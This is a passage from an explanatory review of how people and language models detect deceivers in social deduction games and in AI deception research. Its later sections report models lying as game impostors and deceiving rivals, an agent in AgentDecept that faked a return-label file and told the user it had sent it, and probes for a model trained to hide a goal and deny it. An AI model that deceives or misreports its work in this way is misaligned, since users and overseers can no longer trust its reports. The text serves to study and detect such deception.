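Rewarding the inference directly worked more widely. Zhang and colleagues gave models partial transcripts and rewarded them for identifying the players' sides. The table shows approximate results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. The Avalon figures are the share of players it assigned to the correct side, and the Werewolf figures are F1 scores for identifying the wolves.

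| Point in the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, first mission | 58% | 71% |
| Avalon, second mission | 48% | 85% |
| Avalon, third mission | 41% | 80% |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model got worse at judging who was Good as evidence accumulated. By the third mission, calling every player Good would have been more accurate, since 57% to 67% of players are Good, depending on the size of the game. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning to handle a long transcript.

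The trained model's final accuracy is well above that baseline, and the largest gains came after votes and mission results had built up. This suggests it learned to use players' moves as evidence. But later rounds also contain more talk, and the reward didn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

Instructions alone also helped somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues asked five models playing the village side in Werewolf to state their beliefs about hidden roles, the win rates of all five rose by 1 to 9 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-4B only to plan how to influence others cut its win rate from 21% to 12%, perhaps because a player who persuades others without sound beliefs about their roles can spread mistaken suspicions. Asking it to do both raised the rate to 34%.

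### Teaching a detector to ask what a speaker wants

AVCORP trains a model to write out the kind of reasoning that strategic inference requires. Saad and colleagues built a collection of 250 synthetic five-player Avalon games without special roles, containing 5,000 statements. After every quest, one Good player, called the Investigator, assesses each of the other four players. The Investigator explains the player's behavior first as if they were Good and then as if they were Evil, assigns a level of suspicion, and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, the Investigator also describes what the player wants others to believe.

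The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025, on 225 of the games. The next table shows how often each model named exactly the two Evil players at the end of the 25 remaining games. Random guessing would be right in about four of the 25.

| Model | Games solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
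| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 |

With 25 games, even the gap between 18 and 12 could be due to chance. Training on 225 games from the same source also gave the trained model an advantage.

That source links speech to roles by design. Language models wrote each statement to fit one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, misframing or gaslighting. Some tactics were reserved for Good players and others for Evil ones, and the most skilled players used only these reserved tactics. A detector can therefore succeed by recognizing a style of speech. The quest results alone identified the Evil pair in 12 of the 250 games, so the detector had to get most of its evidence elsewhere.

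The votes also contain a shortcut. Under the rules that generated them, an Evil player who was not on a team never voted against it if the other Evil player was on it. A vote against a team that later failed therefore proved that the voter was Good. Evil players who reject a partner's team to look honest would fool a detector that learned this pattern.

Games between people were a harder test. In 20 six-player games with special roles, the trained versions averaged round-by-round F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 for the untrained model under two prompts. They improved mainly by identifying more of the Evil players. Their final verdicts were not reliably better. They named exactly the right pair in 20% to 47% of games, depending on the training method, compared with 20% and 40% for the untrained model under the two prompts.

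Something in the training evidently carried over to human speech, but the experiment can't show that it was the reasoning about beliefs, because all eight training runs included that reasoning. A model can also reach its verdict by other means and then write a plausible account of what the suspect wants.

### Tests the newest models still need

None of these results comes from an experiment that changed a player's incentives while keeping the player's behavior the same. Patel's ranking comes from ordinary games, He and colleagues measured wins and votes, and AVCORP scores verdicts. Mittal changed the incentives with the Jester but tested only older models. Yang and colleagues included newer models in their preliminary run on accusations but did not vary what an accuser stood to gain.

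An experimenter could turn the game with Harper and Alex into such a test by stopping it just after the Undertaker's report and asking GPT-6 Astra, as a good player, how likely Harper is to be evil. A second copy would get the same transcript with one rule changed, so that the Baron's power ends when the Baron dies. Evil would then lose much more by sacrificing Alex. A model that reasons from incentives should rate Harper less likely to be evil in the second version, while one that relies on Harper's manner, or on the assumption that accurate accusers are good, should give the same answer in both.

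## How well do people find deceivers, and by which skill?

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths when they have no evidence other than the speaker. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports on 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

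A judge's belief that someone is lying is therefore weak evidence that they are. Judges classify 47% of lies as lies, but also 39% of truths. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, the same as for the invented hesitation cue in the first section.

Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60% accuracy, and the best reached 73%. The extreme results came mostly from small samples, so Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance.

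### Judging by motive

The communication researcher Timothy Levine attributes the 54% to a few transparent liars, who usually give themselves away. In his account, most other people lie well, and how honest they seem has nothing to do with how honest they are. The numbers fit a simple version of this idea. If judges always caught one liar in seven and guessed about everyone else, calling 61% of them truthful, they would recognize 61% of truths and about 48% of lies.

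According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally tell the truth and believe one another. In *When to believe lies*, an essay on the philosophy website IAI, Levine adds that people do not consider whether a statement is honest until a motive or some other trigger makes them suspicious.

Motives therefore matter in everyday lie detection. Levine, Kim and Blair tested their role in 2010 using true and false confessions and denials. According to their projected-motive model, people judge honesty by whether the speaker seems to have a reason to lie. A suspect has an obvious reason to falsely deny cheating but no apparent reason to falsely confess to it.

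This is a simple form of strategic inference, because the judge considers what the speaker would gain. It can fail if the judge overlooks a motive, for example when someone confesses falsely to protect a friend. The good players who trusted Harper in Blood on the Clocktower made a similar mistake, because they saw no reason for a Demon to expose a teammate.

Most of the experiments behind the 54% gave judges little chance to reason about motives. The typical judge heard a stranger speak for 52 seconds and had to decide immediately. As Bond and DePaulo acknowledge, psychologists also hid from the judges what the speakers stood to gain. People use such information outside the laboratory. Jurors, for example, discount an expert's testimony after learning that the expert was paid.

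People also discover lies in ways that these experiments exclude. When Park and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had found out about a lie, few mentioned anything the liar did while telling it. The discovery usually took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. These accounts probably understate the role of behavior, because someone who distrusted a liar's manner but never found proof would have no discovery to report.

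Social deduction games provide this kind of evidence. A seer's inspection, a witness to a murder or an eliminated player's card can expose a convincing lie.

### Why a motive to lie is not enough in a game

Players in a social deduction game have good reason to abandon the truth default, because the rules guarantee that someone is hiding a role. But a general motive to lie doesn't help them choose between suspects, because wolves and villagers all want to be seen as villagers and so make the same claim. To tell them apart, players have to ask who gained from a particular vote or accusation.

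Wanting to be believed can make a person look dishonest. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection of studies called 57% of statements truthful when the speakers had no special motive to be believed, and 53% when they had one. In silent video, the figures were 54% and 47%. The two groups of speakers came from different studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed. If the effect carries over to games, arguing desperately against elimination will make a villager seem more suspicious.

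*Why do lie-catchers fail?* reports a correlation of 0.59 between how deceptive and how incompetent speakers seemed. A newcomer to Werewolf who mixes up the rules could therefore attract suspicion in any role.

### A program that outperformed the players

Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, studied people playing Mafia by text. The classifier they trained to tell mafiosi from bystanders was right 70.3% of the time and outperformed the human players.

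The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two sides behaved. The mafiosi spoke more than the bystanders, apparently to win the bystanders' votes, even though talkative players were more likely to leave the game early. If votes caused these early exits, players were voting against people for a behavior that did indicate mafia membership.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Mafiosi do not kill one another at night, so they may speak more only because they survive longer. They may also kill talkative bystanders, which would make talking look risky even if it did not affect votes. The published account is a one-page abstract that does not separate votes from night kills or report whether the researchers adjusted for how long players survived. In the forum games of Mafia, by contrast, mafiosi wrote about as much as everyone else.

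The abstract also omits the human players' accuracy and the proportion of mafiosi. Without that proportion, it is unclear how good 70.3% is. In a game with two mafiosi among ten players, calling everyone a bystander would be right 80% of the time. If the test contained equal numbers from each side and the classifier was equally accurate on both, its verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. That would be considerably stronger evidence than an average human judge's opinion, but much weaker than a revealing vote can be.

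### People and models judging the same matches

The best direct comparison comes from *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Seventeen experienced players played nine-player Werewolf and wrote down their reasons for each decision and their guesses about the other players' roles. The researchers kept 51 matches for testing and gave models the same 484 votes and 5,130 identity guesses to make.

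They also trained Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 open-weight model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate the experienced players, using 331 other games. In the second stage, called MaKTO, it played against a mixture of models and learned from individual moves that the researchers had classified as good or bad. For example, a villager's vote against a wolf counted as good.

The table shows how often players on the village side voted for a wolf, how often they assigned another player to the correct side, and their F1 score for naming wolves.

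| Judge | Votes for a wolf | Correct side | F1 for wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 76.7% | 76.1% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B after both stages | 73.8% | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B after imitation only | 71.1% | 79.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 68.0% | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.4% | 75.2% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B untrained | 66.5% | 63.9% | 0.55 |

The humans voted more accurately than any model, but their lead over the fully trained model could be due to chance. Even if all the votes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. Their lead over GPT-4o is more convincing.

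Both trained versions assigned players to sides slightly more accurately than the humans did, but the humans had a higher F1 score. If both measures cover the same guesses, the humans identified more of the wolves and also accused more innocent players.

The untrained Qwen model's 63.9% accuracy is weaker than it looks, because a villager who called every other player innocent at the start of the game would be right 62.5% of the time. With three wolves among nine players, five of the other eight are on the village side.

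A similar calculation helps show what the humans relied on. A villager who votes at random on the first day has a 37.5% chance of picking a wolf. If the villager spots liars only as well as Bond and DePaulo's average judge, and votes for a player who seems to be lying, the chance rises to about 42%. If the villager read cues as well as the 2020 Mafia classifier, it would be about 59%, assuming equal accuracy for wolves and villagers.

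The experienced players voted for a wolf 77% of the time. This comparison is rough, because they heard much more than 52 seconds of speech and their votes came from every day of the game. Some were also seers who had already identified a wolf. Still, manner alone is unlikely to explain such a high figure, and the players probably got much of their accuracy from inspections, role claims and earlier votes.

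Accurate votes do not mean that each voter reasoned strategically, since players can also vote accurately by following someone who claims to be the seer. Researchers could use the players' written reasons to count how often a vote rested on someone's manner, on the record or on what a suspect stood to gain, though people do not always know why they distrust someone.

### Playing against people

Ye and colleagues also tested their trained model in live games with 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. In 20 matches between a human side and a model side, the model won 12, including five of ten as the village and seven of ten as the wolves. With so few matches, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

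Games that mixed the model with humans gave a similar result. The model won about 62% of its games and the humans averaged 54%, but the margin of error on the model's figure was 8 points. These results suggest that it could compete with experienced players, but win rates don't show that it found deceivers as well as they did. GRAIL provides more direct evidence from another game, Avalon, where it judged parties better than the people it played with, though they were novices.

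The players in Ye and colleagues' live games also had to say whether each of the other participants was a person or a program. They correctly identified GPT-4o 76.6% of the time, but the trained model only 48.9% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how GPT-4o spoke and voted.

People can use behavioral cues well when the cues are strong. GPT-4o sounded unlike an experienced Werewolf player in any role, whereas a wolf sounds much like a villager. People may fail to find wolves by manner mainly because the cues are weak.

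### Matching the choices of strong players

*Beyond Survival* compares models with players on *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf series. Its dataset, WereBench, contains more than 80 games and 48 players. The researchers tested whether models would make the same choices at important moments as the most valuable player on a game's winning side.

| Model | Voted for the same player as the MVP | Identified the opposing side |
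|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 62% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the most MVP votes, while GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents. A model may be able to predict an MVP's vote from the discussion without knowing who the opponents are, especially if the group has already settled on a target.

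A model that disagrees with an MVP is also not always wrong. A village-side MVP may vote for one wolf while the model votes for another, and the model gets no credit. An MVP who is a wolf may vote against a partner to look innocent. The players also had private information, such as a seer's inspections or a wolf's knowledge of its partners, but the models received only public information.

Another part of the test asks models to choose among nine possible readings of a situation or courses of action. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the MVP's strategy 72% of the time and GPT-5 60%. GPT-5-nano scored 32%, which *Beyond Survival* describes as close to random, although random choice would score 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the questions and the wrong answers.

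The human play could be subtle. In one question, player 7 claims to be the guard and argues that the wolves would already have won if the accusations against him were true. He says player 4 would only have to "self-bomb", a move in which a wolf reveals itself and ends the day, and the wolves could then kill player 11. Since this hasn't happened, he argues, he must be innocent.

Player 7 is a wolf, and he is telling his partner what to do. His role lets him kill twice a night once the other wolves are gone, so losing player 4 would bring the wolves closer to winning. To uncover the plan, a villager would have to work out how many kills the wolves could still make and who would benefit if player 4 followed the suggestion, because listening for nervousness would not reveal it.

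The models seem to have relied mostly on the content of players' speeches rather than the wording, at least when voting and guessing about opponents. With neutral summaries in place of the speeches, the average score on these two tasks rose by about three percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and by one point for GPT-5. These changes are no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs. As in the earlier rewording experiment, though, scores that don't depend on wording are not in themselves evidence of strategic inference.

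No people took the WereBench test, so it is unclear whether the best model's 78% is above or below human level. Another strong player might also disagree with the MVP on a quarter of the votes.

### Trust in Secret Hitler

Bauer compared models with human players of Secret Hitler, a game in which a liberal majority faces a hidden fascist team that includes Hitler. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards and discards one, then the chancellor enacts one of the remaining two. The president can blame a fascist policy on an unlucky draw, so the policy is weaker evidence than a failed quest in Avalon.

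The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have been enacted. The liberals can therefore lose immediately by approving the wrong government.

The next table shows how often players voted to approve a government. The human figures come from about 1,000 games played online by experienced players, whom Bauer grouped by their Elo rating on the site.

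| Player | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–7 | Round 8 onward | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated above 1650 | 65% | 52% | 48% | 53% |
| Humans rated 1650 or below | 72% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 72% | 63% | 45% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 65% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 94% | 83% | 95% |

The stronger human players were more cautious early on, when there was little evidence. Bauer notes that people sometimes reject a government so that the nomination passes to someone they trust more. Most of the models approved governments far more readily, which Bauer attributes to training that rewards agreeable answers.

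However, caution doesn't show that a player can detect deceivers, because a player who rejects half of all governments at random would look as careful as one who rejects the right half. The settings also differed, as most of the human games had seven human players, while each model played in a five-player game with four simple programs. This could help explain why the human games lasted 12.9 rounds on average and the models' games only about eight.

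To compare decisions more directly, Bauer took situations near the end of human games and asked models to nominate a chancellor and vote. The table shows how often their votes matched those of the human players, counting only cases where the model's nominee was on the same side as the human's.

| Player | Agreement with the human vote |
|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 87% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without written reasoning | 62% |
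| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% |
| Random choice | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% |

Bauer takes this as evidence that models make worse decisions than a structured program. But the program does not try to find deceivers. It always votes yes as a liberal, and as a fascist it votes no unless a fascist is part of the government. Its 87% agreement with the human votes shows that votes in these situations followed a simple pattern, but it is little evidence of how well the humans judged anyone's role.

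Bauer measured detection separately by asking models that played as liberals to name everyone's role after each round. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B was the most accurate, at 44%, which Bauer compares with 37.5% for random guessing. A liberal in a five-player game faces two other liberals, one fascist and Hitler, so calling everyone a liberal would have scored 50%. Models could also answer "unknown", which counted as wrong. Bauer reports no corresponding figure for people.

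In the human games, Bauer had a language model label the persuasion techniques in players' messages, such as appeals to authority or friendship. The mix of techniques did not differ significantly between liberals and fascists, which suggests that listeners could not have learned much from it. However, the labeler's F1 score against human labels was only 0.10, so its errors could have hidden a real difference.

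### What gives people or models an advantage

Bond and DePaulo's results suggest that players who can see and hear one another don't have a large advantage over models that read transcripts. In experiments that compared these formats directly, people judged lies about as well from a written transcript as from sound or from video with sound. They did worse with silent video, and those who saw only the speaker's face performed at chance. A model that reads *Panda Kill* without seeing the players may therefore miss little useful information.

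Professional experience with liars doesn't seem to help much. In 19 studies, police officers, judges and other experts were no more accurate than other people who judged the same statements. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) found that detectives were no better than students at telling true confessions from false ones, but were more confident.

Experience with a game teaches players what each role can know, which claims are risky and when a wolf might sacrifice a partner. This knowledge mainly helps with strategic inference. A model's performance compared with novices is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against the experienced players in Ye and colleagues' study.

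Knowing the other players can also help. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection were right 56% of the time when they had already seen or heard the speaker and 52% when they had not. The models that Ye and colleagues trained had a similar advantage, because training and test games came from the same 17 players.

People in a live game can also question a suspect and see how others react. A model that reads the transcript can't choose the questions, but it benefits from the ones people asked and the suspicions they voiced. If several good players have pointed out a contradiction, the model only has to recognize that they are right, so it may score higher than if it had to find the contradiction itself.

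These comparisons are limited evidence about current models because the models they tested are older. Ye and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o and Claude from August and October 2024, and the models in the other two comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Experienced humans were better than the untrained models of 2024 at voting out wolves. Training Qwen2.5-72B to imitate human games closed less than half of that gap, while imitation followed by play against other models closed most of it. Nobody has yet tested the models of late 2026 on the 51 matches.

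## What can the games tell us about detecting deception elsewhere?

Experienced Werewolf players voted for a wolf 77% of the time, but the rules gave them help that people rarely have when trying to catch a liar elsewhere.

| What a game supplies | What is usual outside a game | Skill it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Players know that deceivers exist, and how many | There may be none | Strategic inference |
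| The rules permit lying | Liars risk guilt, punishment and their reputation | Strategic inference |
| Everyone knows the payoffs | People often hide what they stand to gain | Strategic inference |
| Players learn the roles at the end | Many lies never come to light | Cue reading |
| Everyone must vote | People can stay silent or put off a decision | Strategic inference |

Knowing the number of deceivers lets players rule out combinations, as when two failed quests cleared Eve. It only helps someone reading cues decide how many people to suspect. According to truth-default theory, people outside a game often don't ask whether someone is lying.

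Werewolf allows players to lie, which probably makes behavioral cues fainter because a wolf has little reason to feel guilty. It also means other players can assume that a wolf will lie whenever lying helps. Outside the game, many people who would gain from a lie tell the truth anyway, so a motive to lie is weaker evidence of lying. Investigators may also have to find out what the motive is, which Werewolf players already know from the rules.

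Learning the roles at the end lets players check whether the people who sounded evasive were wolves. Without that feedback, someone can trust a useless cue for years. A card revealed during the game also helps strategic inference, as Ben's did with Anna.

Because voting is compulsory, wolves must leave a record of choices that have consequences. Villagers must also vote early, when they may have little evidence except how the other players sound.

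Strategic inference therefore has more to lose than cue reading when people leave the game, although cue reading is weak to begin with.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when players don't know that anyone has secret information. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent who finds it alone. An agent who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent learns from the program which room that is. In the basic version, the others don't know that anyone has been told.

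In that version, honest warnings rarely kept every other agent out of the death room. At least one entered in 88% of the games in which the informed agent was honest, and in 81% even when it named the room. When the program told everyone that one unnamed agent knew which room it was, the rate fell from 88% to 0.4% (1 of 229 games).

The agents in the basic version had good reason to doubt the warnings. As far as they knew, nobody could have identified the death room, and anyone who wanted a food room to themselves had a motive to scare others away.

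### The effect of base rates

Suppose a detector catches 70% of deceivers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 300 players, 100 of them deceivers, it flags 70 deceivers and 20 others, so 78% of its accusations are right. If the 100 deceivers are instead in a group of 100,000 people, it still flags 70 of them but also flags 9,990 others, so only 0.7% of its accusations are right.

| Share of people who are deceivers | Share of accusations that are right |
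|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 78% |
| 1 in 20 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |

The detector is equally good in every row, with a likelihood ratio of 7. If one person in a thousand is a deceiver, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.07% for half of the people it flags to be deceivers. The detector could still help decide whom to investigate further, since it narrows 100,000 people to about 10,000 who include most of the deceivers.

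The board game Diplomacy comes closer to ordinary conversation in this respect. Seven players each control a country, negotiate in private, and then reveal their orders at the same time. Nobody has a hidden role, and anyone may lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human games in which players had marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (about 5%) as lies.

The detectors were tested on 1,000 of the messages, including 80 lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, flagged 45.5% of the messages, and only 9.5% of those were lies. Flagging messages at random would have been right 8% of the time. Llama's likelihood ratio was about 1.2, the same as that of the average human judge in Bond and DePaulo's collection.

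Wongkamjan and colleagues built a second detector that considers what each side would gain from a proposal. It uses a value function, which estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves, from Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level. The detector calculates three quantities:

- bait: what the recipient gains by accepting, if the sender keeps the promise
- switch: what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it
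- edge: what the sender gains if the recipient goes along

A classifier combines these with the wording of the message. It caught only 24% of the lies, but 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, with one false alarm. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, though one error is too few for a reliable estimate. At that rate, if one message in a thousand were a lie, about 18% of the messages it flagged would be lies.

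This suggests that reasoning about incentives can provide the strong evidence needed to detect rare lies, but it doesn't show how much the incentives contributed, because the classifier also used wording and was trained on human lies. The method also depends on knowing the payoffs. Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal the program could evaluate.

### Role, falsehood and intent

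Games often treat three things as one: having a deceiver's role, saying something false, and intending to mislead. In Werewolf, they can occur separately.

| Example | Deceiver's role | False statement | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf accurately recalls Carol's vote to draw attention away from a partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wolf misremembers a vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| A villager sincerely says that an innocent player is a wolf | No | Yes | No |
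| The seer denies being the seer to survive the night | No | Yes | Yes |

Saad and colleagues define deception as trying to make others form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Their list of tactics for Avalon players includes "truthful misdirection" for Evil and "sincere false belief" for Good. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false.

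Roles are the easiest labels to collect because the game program assigns them, but a detector trained on them can learn any difference between the roles, including differences unrelated to deception. Cui and colleagues used role labels in their Werewolf study, and they warn against treating their results as a lie detector or using them to judge human speakers. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) labels individual Avalon messages instead, because players on both sides may lie.

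The definition of deception can greatly change how much of it is found. Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent as deceptive in 73% of 392 basic games. They put only one game in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. In nearly all the other deceptive games, the agent suggested the death room to someone else, kept quiet, or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. A detector that looks only for false statements could miss many of these.

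### Does a model that plays a liar show how it would behave unprompted?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model told to play a liar may be like an actor, who says false things without trying to fool anyone. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a guard hiding a breach at a secure facility from the president, it described its own posture and facial expression as if writing a novel. After similar prompts, telling a model to stop roleplaying almost always made it return to its own identity.

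A learned response differs from deception that depends on what the target believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works. If it changes tactics when its owner looks skeptical, it may be considering what the owner thinks. A wolf player's lies are likewise better evidence of strategy if the player changes them when the others learn something new.

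Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Among Us* that a game is a good proxy for situations in which deception helps a model reach its goal. They gave models the rules of Among Us but no examples of deceit, and the models playing impostors came up with their own lies. The models had probably read about the game in training, so the lies may not have been original. Even so, a lie that works in a game shows that the model can mislead a listener, regardless of the model's internal processes.

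Games are therefore better evidence of a model's ability to deceive than of how often it would deceive unasked. *Four Bridges* comes closer to measuring the second, because it assigns no agent the role of deceiver. The rate of deception ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. But the prompt asked every agent to maximize its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, which a model could easily read as an invitation to deceive. Adding a warning that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Opus 5's behavior, lowering its rate to 76%. The models may have treated the deaths as part of a game.

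Opus 5 behaved very differently in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark gives models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as failing tools or threats of replacement, and checks their reports against what they did. One agent couldn't forward a return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the label. Opus 5 produced no deceptive reports in the runs that the judge could classify.

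*AgentDecept* measures misleading reports to a user, while *Four Bridges* also counts silence toward a rival. Still, a model that deceived its rivals in every basic game was honest with the user it worked for, so a model's deception rate in a game is a poor predictor of how honest it will be with its users.

### From a fantasy quest to a hospital

Researchers can make a game more realistic by keeping its rules and changing its story. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) did this in *LieCraft* because players may suspend their normal standards inside a game, which game designers call the "magic circle" effect. Their hidden-role game has ten settings, including a fantasy quest, childcare, hospital care and finance, and its scenarios include loan underwriting. They ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models from 2025 or earlier.

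At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to be Cooperators or Defectors. They play cards that help or harm the mission, and the program shuffles the cards before revealing them. After a discussion, the Cooperators can accuse someone. Unlike villagers in Werewolf, they don't know how many deceivers there are, if any.

Olson and colleagues report accusations as a score adjusted for difficulty, not as the percentage that were correct. When one of the four other players is a Defector, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25, and accusing no one earns 0.5. Random accusations would average 0.06 points, while the models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7. If every mission had exactly one Defector and the Cooperators always accused someone, those scores would mean that 45% to 56% of accusations were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. But the number of Defectors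 varied, so the models' real accuracy could be quite different.

The setting clearly affected who chose to deceive. The table shows how often five of the models chose to be Cooperators.

| Model | Fantasy | Childcare | Hospital | Average of all ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 89% | 97% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 75% | 79% | 78% |
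| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 19% | 36% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 22% | 29% | 20% |

Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were more willing to deceive in the fantasy game than in the childcare or hospital versions, as the idea of the magic circle predicts. Gemma did the opposite, so a realistic story doesn't make every model more honest.

There are no separate accusation scores for each setting, so we don't know whether the story affected detection. Comparing such scores would also be difficult, because a correct guess is easier when there are more Defectors. Even the hospital version has points, cards and a formal accusation, so success there is only weak evidence that a model would notice deception in a real hospital. Skills carry over imperfectly even from one game to another, as He and colleagues found when they tested their trained models on new games.

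### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of its words. This resembles cue reading because it relies on a signal that accompanies deceit, not on what the speaker stands to gain. An internal signal may be harder to disguise than hesitation, but it is still useful only if it appears much more often when the model is deceptive than when it is honest.

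Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Microsoft's Phi-4, using examples of honest and dishonest text from outside the game, and tested them on Among Us. They measured the chance that a probe would score a random deceptive action above a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the best set of outside examples, that chance was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

Something these probes had learned about dishonesty evidently carried over to the game. But the researchers note that their deception label, which came from GPT-4o-mini, was closely correlated with being an impostor. The probes may have detected the role assigned in the prompt rather than an intention to mislead. The lying label has a similar weakness, because crewmates almost never lied. Truthful impostors and lying crewmates would provide a better test.

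The same study tried ten features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate components. Software labels each feature according to the texts that activate it. A feature labeled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. Four others scored exactly 0.5. A feature for contexts involving deception scored 0.182, meaning it was usually more active in crewmates, perhaps because it responded to players discussing lies rather than telling them.

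In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found labels even less reliable. They adapted Secret Hitler into a single scene in which other players ask the hidden Fascist leader which side it is on. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, though some had only two trials. In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. The only feature that activated reliably was labeled as secrecy in interactions. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features up or down didn't stop the lies, although the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

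A feature's label is no better evidence of deception than a popular belief about how liars behave. Researchers have to measure how often the feature is active in lies and in honest statements, as they would with hesitation or eye contact.

In a separate test about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabeled features did separate responses that made an illegal trade from those that refused. In a similar analysis of a smaller model with labeled features, the features that differed most included "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". These differences may reflect only whether the response placed a trade.

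Hollinsworth and colleagues designed a test that removes such differences. They used two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31. Nobody could have told the two apart by tone or wording, so the models' internal activity provided evidence that a Werewolf player doesn't have. But if only one denial in a thousand were a lie, just 3% of the denials it flagged would be lies.

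The probe looks for statements that the model believes are false, so a wolf could evade it by misleading others with true statements. An investigator can address this by asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and reading the model's activity as it answers.

A probe can detect a lie only if the model represents its answer as false while giving it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, testing the model only with free users would miss its deception of business customers.
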